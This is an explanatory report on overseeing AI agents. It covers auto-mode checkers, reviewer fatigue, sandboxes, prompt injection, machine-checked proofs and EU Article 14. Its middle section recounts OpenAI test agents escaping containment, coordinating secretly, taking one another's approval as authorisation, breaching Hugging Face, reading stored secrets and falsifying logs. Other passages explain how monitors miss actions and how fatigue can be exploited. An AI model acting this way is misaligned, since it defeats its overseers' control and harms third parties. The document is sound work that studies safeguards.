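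Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reduce the misses in Codex or Qwen Code.

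This qualifies the finding that a person adds only 0.6 points. The commands in Anthropic's study were dangerous whatever the user wanted, so a model could recognise them from general knowledge. The actions in Yang and colleagues' test were wrong because of something the user knew but hadn't said. A user who read the permission prompt might notice that the files belonged to a colleague, though the test did not cover whether people do. Stating the limits at the start takes one sentence and does not depend on anyone staying alert.

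### When more prompts make the agent less safe

An employer could also have the checker send doubtful actions to a person instead of blocking them. Turan's simulation, mentioned earlier for its reviewer who tires, tests how many actions to send. An AI model gives each of 125 actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to the reviewer. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, and deliberately included many hard cases.

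The reviewer's reliability, or chance of catching a dangerous action, follows this formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of cases reviewed so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th case, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

A dangerous action can get through because the model scored it too low or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces scoring misses but increases reviewer errors. With C = 25, the safest setting sends 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of dangerous actions get through. If all 125 actions go to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, because nearly half the cases arrive after the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 20%. Limits on alarms for plant operators rest on similar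 reasoning.

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when a guard escalates 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer is so fatigued after 50 harmless actions that the malicious one has a 40% chance of approval. When the guard escalates only 26%, the reviewer is still alert after 50 harmless actions and catches the malicious one.

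The main result follows from the assumed shape of the fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action when fresh, but real reviewers may start much lower. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session. If a reviewer never catches more than 17% of the dangerous actions they see, at least 83% will get through at any threshold, because Turan's guard can't block actions. Choosing the best threshold would then matter much less than having a checker that can block.

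It's also unclear what a reviewer should count as dangerous. Turan asked AI models to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45.

### Sandboxes

When the feature first appeared in March, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that agents should instead run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. A sandbox blocks a forbidden connection every time, whatever the agent or an attacker writes. Willison distrusts AI checkers because they are not deterministic, so the same command may pass once and fail the next time. The test by Yang and colleagues showed this inconsistency. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions in three separate rounds and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

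Willison worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is reassuring about the models but is weak evidence that the checker works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Also, by the rule of three, the true success rate could be as high as about 4% even though all 72 attacks failed.

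In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (August 2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He also described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the download tool secretly copies the user's data. The command looks like a normal part of the job. A sandbox with no access to private data or unknown addresses would contain the damage even if nobody recognised the attack.

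Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. Sandboxes also can't distinguish harmful actions from useful ones, so a sandbox that lets an agent edit a folder will generally also let it ruin the files there.

The two safeguards can work together. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no network access by default. The agent lists the addresses it needs, and if the checker approves them, Claude Code opens them for that command only. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) goes further. It runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the checker a short report of what changed. In one case, a user asked for a database update, and the program that performed it also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request. The new system blocked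 it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. However, a trial run can't reveal some consequences, such as what a customer will do after receiving a mistaken email.

### Production changes

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers use) themselves, even though it has reported that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. Letting auto mode handle routine work could make this review more manageable, leaving a user with five production changes to read in a day instead of hundreds of prompts. But testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that fewer prompts won't be enough and that reviewers also need to see what each change will do.

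Claude Code users can write a rule that forces a prompt for a particular command even in auto mode. The rule matches the command as written, so it may miss another command with the same effect. It is safer to keep production passwords away from the agent, so that it can prepare a change to production but a person has to carry it out. Some of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed already prefer to make risky changes, such as deleting files, by hand.

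## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Claude Code's checker reviews an action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI had no similar check on a series of security tests it ran in July 2026. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents taking the tests escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They did this mainly to learn how the tests would be scored. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it gives customers to measure what the models could do without them.

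### Seventy thousand messages

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Unlike the supervised team of agents on a proof project, this group had no person setting it up or following its work.

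Reading the messages at one a minute would take one person 1,167 hours, or nearly seven months of eight-hour working days. The messages arrived at more than nine a minute, so keeping up would have taken about ten people reading at once. Even a minute each is optimistic, because about 6,000 of the items were files, and Wijk and colleagues found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

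They also received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' thoughts and actions, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

The attack itself was much smaller. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, according to its forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is one action every 22 seconds on average, so three reviewers working at once could have kept up while spending a minute on each action. The count leaves out any actions Hugging Face couldn't recover, and the actions probably came in bursts. Still, OpenAI failed to stop the attack because nobody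 there knew which of its agents' actions that week to review, not because the attack was too fast.

Some agents sought approval from each other rather than from people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part.

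### Who noticed, and when

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline to rebuild it |
| July 7 | Security tests resume |
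| July 9, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12 | Agents have administrator-level access, less than 13 hours after running code on one server |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19, 12:03 | An OpenAI alert flags other activity by agents |
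| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The attack has two start dates because the agents first worked from a machine outside Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to July 11–13.

On Saturday, July 11, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server just after 9 a.m. and had administrator-level access by about 10 p.m. (both times are for San Francisco, where OpenAI is based). A team that met every weekday would not have met until Monday, after all of this had happened.

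Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after that first command. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software uses an AI model to sort security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse the attack log, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own computers.

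OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until more than eight days after the first command. That was at least 15 times as long as the agents had needed to gain administrator-level access. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert on July 19 concerned agents inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack itself, OpenAI might have taken longer to understand what its staff had found.

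Even after the alert, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Much of the harm inside OpenAI therefore came from the delay in stopping the runs rather than the delay in detecting the problem.

### Warnings before the break-in

Three of OpenAI's human checks produced a warning before the agents reached Hugging Face. The team that noticed the message board in late May had the right information six weeks early, but the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

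People investigated the June 27 alert. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to agents using a message board to move around the network, then advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but one may be that the agents had been told to attack software as part of the test, so signs of an attack could look like the assigned work. OpenAI also doesn't say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which would help show whether the mistaken decision was also careless.

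On July 5, after agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, fixed the weakness, and let the tests resume two days later. But the agents were still looking for ways out, and by early on July 8 some had reached the internet again.

People at OpenAI read the warnings, whereas staff at Knight Capital generally didn't read the warning emails. On June 27, people at OpenAI still had two weeks to prevent the break-in by stopping the tests. More reviewers would not have helped if they had reached the same conclusion or told the same few colleagues.

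It is unclear who had the authority to stop a run. On-call staff could evidently recommend stopping one, and OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. OpenAI's two accounts, both published on August 26, also differ in how strongly they criticize the early response. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's summary says they "should have".

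### Monitoring that reports and monitoring that blocks

Before the incident, OpenAI checked most use of its internal coding agents with monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and actions and report suspicious cases to staff. OpenAI says these monitors did not run on the tests in this incident, so the agents it had told to attack software got less scrutiny of this kind than the agents writing its code.

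A monitor that raises alerts can examine a long sequence of actions and detect a pattern that no single action reveals, without slowing the agent down. But by the time it raises an alert, the agent has already acted, and a person still has to decide what to do. The monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which agents had falsified the results of some commands. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

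A blocking monitor holds an action until the check is finished, as Claude Code's checker does. OpenAI's Codex has a similar "auto-review" mode for actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

That result doesn't show that the reviewer would have stopped the attack, because a blocked agent can try something else. Suppose a checker stops nine dangerous actions in ten, and each attempt is independent. An agent that makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. If the system ends the run at the third block, the chance falls to 27%. But if ten agents share what they learn, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, even if each run ends at its third block. On July 11 one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's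 servers, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it. A stop mechanism for agents that communicate therefore has to halt the whole group.

Blocking is also difficult in a hacking test. OpenAI's customer safeguards would have flagged the exercises themselves as unsafe, so a checker would have to permit an attack on the assigned target but forbid the same attack on anything else. Network isolation can enforce part of that distinction without judging the agent's intent.

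OpenAI could have focused its monitoring where trouble was most likely. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved exercises made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI found this link only afterward, but even without predicting the attack, it could have flagged agents that were stuck for a long time on an unsolved exercise.

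### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour, and they can end the run. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

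The last rule may matter most because it changes what happens when people are unsure. A severe alert now stops the activity unless someone can show that the alert is false, whereas in June the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. If staff had paused the agents within an hour of the July 19 alert, the pause would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule could still fail if staff treat real but familiar behaviour as a false alarm, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its monitors raise false alarms.

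British nuclear regulators also use a 30-minute period, but they expect automatic systems to handle the fault during that time, while OpenAI's rule lets the agents keep running as people decide. In half an hour, agents working at the average rate of the Hugging Face attack would take about 80 more actions. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. It is also developing a tool to halt every run of a given test or type of agent across the company.

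OpenAI's changes to isolation don't depend on anyone responding to an alert. The company is cutting outside connections from its research computers, barring high-risk work from the internet, and adding separate layers of network control so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out. It had tested and approved the previous environment, so it now plans to have its own models attack the new controls continuously.

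OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a different incident. An earlier page would also have helped only if the people who received it had acted, and those on call on June 27 did not act.

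OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models while it strengthened security. By August 26, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, but the largest planned run of that training stage was still on hold.

### Limits on the outside investigation

Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the review period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. They agreed not to assess the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned changes, so the only public account of why staff let the tests continue comes from OpenAI.

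OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. They acknowledge that concern about how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators influenced some judgement calls in the drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

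Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

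Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They want investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

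OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, as Platformer notes. The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable models, but that duty may not cover the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI never put it on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can demand records of the June 27 decision, which the outside investigators had agreed not to assess.

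## Peer review of machine-written mathematical proofs

OpenAI's staff had no fixed rule for telling an assigned attack from an unauthorised one, but mathematicians have one for judging proofs. A proof is correct if each step follows from the steps before it. Checking this is slow. A journal editor sends a paper to one or more referees, usually unpaid specialists, who read the argument, fill in steps the author skipped as obvious, and ask about any they can't fill in.

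Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Several mathematicians began checking the proof, and Anthropic recounts that two months later a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to close it, with some help from his former student Richard Taylor.

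Referees can also finish without reaching a verdict. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74% of space. The proof combined some 300 pages of argument with a large computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of the calculation. The journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step. His team finished it in August 2014, after more than ten years.

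### The release of October 6

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that its AI had written about 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the AI about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the best-known conjecture about prime numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, and puts the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A referee who checked one paper per 40-hour week would need almost 14 years to check them all.

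OpenAI asked AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, how to publish its results. According to Wang Fang (2026), in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, a Chinese account of a report in *Nature*, the group advised releasing the results before people had checked them or even understood them all. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, agreed. He thinks it is wasteful for people to keep working on a theorem that already has a proof. Under this policy, refereeing happens after release. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

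Others saw the release as an attack on refereeing. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call it "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it. They now expect a large number of unread papers to exhaust the attention mathematicians need to do this.

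*How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, has capped how many papers one person can submit. The cap limits volume regardless of quality, as a trading firm's throttle does with orders. It would not have slowed OpenAI, which posted its papers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Some journals already accept machine-written proofs accompanied by articles written by people. By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted such work from the company Axiom Math, whose proofs were also machine-checked, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants every journal to require detailed disclosure of AI use. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, would do without journals. Trombetti (2026) has set up a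 site, described in *ProofForum*, where mathematicians can publicly examine and correct AI-written results. However, disclosure doesn't reduce the time reviewers need to read a proof, and a public forum relies on the same few specialists as the journals.

Many mathematicians now use an AI model to check drafts for mistakes before posting them. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) compares arXiv papers from before August 2026 with those from August and September. The share with a major error fell from 5.95% of 656 papers to 1.46% of 137. The second figure represents only two papers, but if the error rate had not changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding so few. The comparison counts errors found by searching for counterexamples. If that search relied on models like the ones authors use, authors may have removed the errors it can find and left the rest.

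### How a proof checker works

A *proof assistant* replaces the referee's line-by-line reading with a computation. The one that most of these projects use, Lean, works like this:

1. A person or an AI model writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. They write a proof, which can use earlier theorems and call on programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary inferences.
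4. A small program called the *kernel* tests each inference against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.
5. Lean can list the axioms (unproved assumptions) on which the theorem rests. This exposes a proof that simply assumes its own conclusion.

The kernel is an automated checker, but it doesn't check arguments for plausibility. Mathematicians need to trust only the kernel and its rules, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

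Checking a proof takes little computation because the kernel doesn't repeat the search that found it. It takes some trial and error to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to confirm that 83 × 97 works. If a proof has 20 steps and the prover could make ten plausible moves at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences to search, but the kernel checks only the 20 steps of the one that worked. Checking time therefore depends on the length and complexity of the finished proof.

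Here is Fermat's Last Theorem as a formal statement:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers, the second gives the conditions on them, and the third gives the conclusion. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Lean blog, Xena, shows what happens if the writer forgets to require positive numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes both sides equal and the statement false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it.

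A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof can succeed and the writer then misses the warning that a failed proof can give. If the writer added the condition n < 2 by mistake, no number would satisfy both conditions on n. Lean would then accept a one-line proof, because a claim about all such numbers is true when there are none.

The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's developers fixed one in the summer of 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Such bugs matter more with AI provers than with people, because training that rewards a model for getting proofs accepted also rewards it for exploiting them. Checking proofs with a second, independently written kernel gives some protection, since a false proof would have to get past both.

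### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

From August 7 to 17, 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean. The agents proved 29,511 theorems that the final one depends on, or about one every 32 seconds. If a specialist needed an hour to check each theorem, more than a hundred specialists would have had to work around the clock to keep up.

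Anthropic describes one researcher, Tianyi Peng, directing the agents, though its detailed log, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, mentions a small team. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities during the run, for example by telling the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

He could supervise so lightly because of Prove2Me, a platform that he and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a tree of statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents look up which pieces are ready to prove. Prove2Me marks a statement as proved only when Lean has accepted a proof of it and of everything beneath it, so no agent could report unfinished work as finished. Earlier attempts without the platform had failed because agents lost track of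 the state of the project.

Agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, but the reviews could miss errors. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma (a minor theorem needed for a larger one) because it had argued about a case that it should have calculated. Another agent found a counterexample before anyone worked on a proof. Without the counterexample, the mistake would have wasted time but not made the final theorem wrong, because Lean would have rejected every proof of the lemma.

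A manager would have struggled to plan around the agents' forecasts. On the fifth morning, the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so Anthropic's team rebuilt everything outside the platform as a single project. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. The team then ran the proof through a second kernel and a tool called comparator. According to Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, the user supplies a reference file with the theorem and a list of permitted axioms, and comparator checks the submitted proof against both, so an agent can't pass by changing the theorem.

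Even checking that takes little effort can require expensive equipment. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to build the proof, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a larger machine.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the project in November with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. One agent led the other 999. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first project's. They had a head start, because people gave them 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first project. This time, people did most of their supervision before the run.

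Lean checks agents' proofs but not their other actions on the computer, so Anthropic gave each agent a sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterward. OpenAI's agents had found their own way to exchange messages, but Anthropic's agents shared notes through a database that the company provided, and all their traffic passed through a gateway. Buzzard also used a sandbox to build the earlier proof, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

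### The classification of finite simple groups

On October 26, Axiom Math released a machine-checked version of a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A *group* is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite *simple* groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists all of them. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

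In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. They covered the equivalent of 625 published pages a day and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in total, or about 21 lines a second. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

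The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a way around the flawed published argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true. The errors are a problem for DeMillo and Lipton's argument, because about a hundred experts had written, read and used the classification proof, and mechanical checking still found errors in it. The experts had nevertheless reached the right conclusion, which suggests that their shared understanding can be correct even when a step in the written proof is wrong.

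### What people still have to check

Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the authors intended. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Few of these lines are in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts review. At a minute a line, a specialist could read the definitions in two or three working weeks, far less time than reading 43.1 million lines would take. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

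Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. That evidence is stronger against some mistakes than others. If the definition of one exceptional group described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. But if a definition also admitted other groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended and the proof would still pass.

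Readers also have to check that the Lean code and the paper prove the same thing. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found that the code for about 38 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it does. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

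Checking that a proof's final statement matches the intended theorem doesn't establish what its intermediate theorems mean. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the original papers. He found no mathematical error, but some results were narrower than the published theorems. This doesn't affect the final theorem, which is stated correctly, but a mathematician who reused one of the narrower results as the general theorem could draw a false conclusion.

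Lean also doesn't check whether a result matters. It would accept any number of true statements about arithmetic that nobody needs. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. He was impressed instead by the progress in formalisation, which he expects to reduce referees' workload.

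DeMillo and Lipton's objection is strongest when it concerns understanding. Anthropic published its proof without comments, and according to the proof's documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. About two in five of its theorem statements repeat a statement in another file word for word. Mathlib has more than 2,600 proposed additions waiting and requires contributors to understand any AI-written content they submit. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation for human readers, but it suggests that formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with AI-written mathematics. Referees who no longer have to look for errors could spend that time considering what mathematicians can learn from a proof, but journals would have to request that kind of report.

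### Actions without a complete specification

Lean can replace line-by-line checking because a correct theorem statement contains everything a proof has to achieve. Few tasks come with such a statement. Even for a program that sorts a list, the programmer has to require both that the output be in ascending order and that it contain the same items as the input, since a program that always returns an empty list meets the first requirement. An employer who wants an agent to refund deserving customers can't write an equally complete rule, because whether a customer deserves a refund depends on what happened to the parcel, what the seller promised and what the employer would consider fair in a case nobody foresaw.

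Formal checking works best for software whose purpose can be defined precisely. Engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and its specification is that those instructions must behave as the original program does. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested several compilers on randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them. The bugs in CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved its core correct, were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

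A team can also prove a single property of a program that has no complete specification. It could require that a member's balance always equal charges minus refunds, which would have exposed the faulty function in the code review experiment described earlier. It could also prove that a payment system never pays out more than a fixed sum in a day, whatever an agent requests. Unlike tests, these proofs cover every input, but they don't check whether the input is true. If a courier records a delivered parcel as lost, a refund program can satisfy every proven rule and still issue a refund for it.

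## European law on human oversight and its critics

A proof checker can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund or a candidate deserves an interview, so someone still has to judge what the machine has done. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its Article 14 requires companies to build *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them.

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs independent safety certification under EU law. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, in areas such as hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure. Writing code, trading shares and proving theorems are not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not cover most of the agents described so far. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a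 system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work.

### What Article 14 requires

The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

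The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
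- (e) intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar device that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provision on automation bias requires only awareness of it, which may not change what people do. In the developer survey described earlier, developers who had heard of security problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without looking closely.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one mistaken match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in a hundred. The real gain is probably smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistakes. A false match can do great harm in law enforcement, migration,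 border control and asylum, but the EU or a member state can waive the rule by law in these areas if it considers two checks disproportionate.

### When it applies, and to which agents

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to products a year later, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for products.

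The European Commission said the delay would help ensure that technical standards were ready before the rules applied. Most members of the body that writes those standards come from industry, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). In late November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

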